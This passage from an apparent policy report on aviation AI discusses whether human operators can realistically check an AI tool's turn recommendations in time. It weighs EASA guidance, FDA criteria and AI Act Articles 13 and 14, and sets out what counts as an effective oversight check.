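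The team then has to test the new design on busy controllers. Suppose 20 of them each receive one turn based on a lagging report, and 18 reject it. The measured rejection rate is 90 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could be as low as about 68 per cent. Neither EASA's concept paper nor the AI Act gives a figure to compare this with. The team should therefore set its own pass mark before the trial and justify it by the harm an accepted error would cause.

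### A screen that nobody has time to open

The first design met EXP-16 although the busy controller could not have used it. Critics can fairly object that a design can easily meet a requirement to make information available without helping the operator. A developer adds a "details" button and an inspector confirms that it works, but the operator never has nine seconds to press it. After an accident, the organisation might even blame the operator for not looking.

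The objection is strongest against Article 13, which a manual can largely satisfy, and against the FDA's fourth criterion, which depends on what the developer intends. Other provisions partly answer it. The FDA now considers urgency when judging whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation. EASA's objectives on timing and on requests both apply, so a button that works too slowly meets only the one on requests. Article 14 calls for effective oversight, and oversight is hard to call effective if operators cannot open the screen in time.

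EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, addresses the problem most directly. It states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The paper has no legal force, but an inspector who asked the developer of the turn software that question would soon learn about the busy controller's six seconds.

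The question could matter in practice because of a principle in the same paper about AI tools that approved aviation organisations use in their work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need formal qualification, meaning evidence that it is fit for its purpose. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should have qualification that matches the risk.

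For recommendations, this would mean that a developer could count the operator's check as a safeguard only after showing that operators can complete it in time and with independent data. A details button that operators have no time to press would not qualify. Without a qualifying check, the safety assessment would have to treat the turn as if nobody checked it, and the software would need stronger evidence of its reliability.
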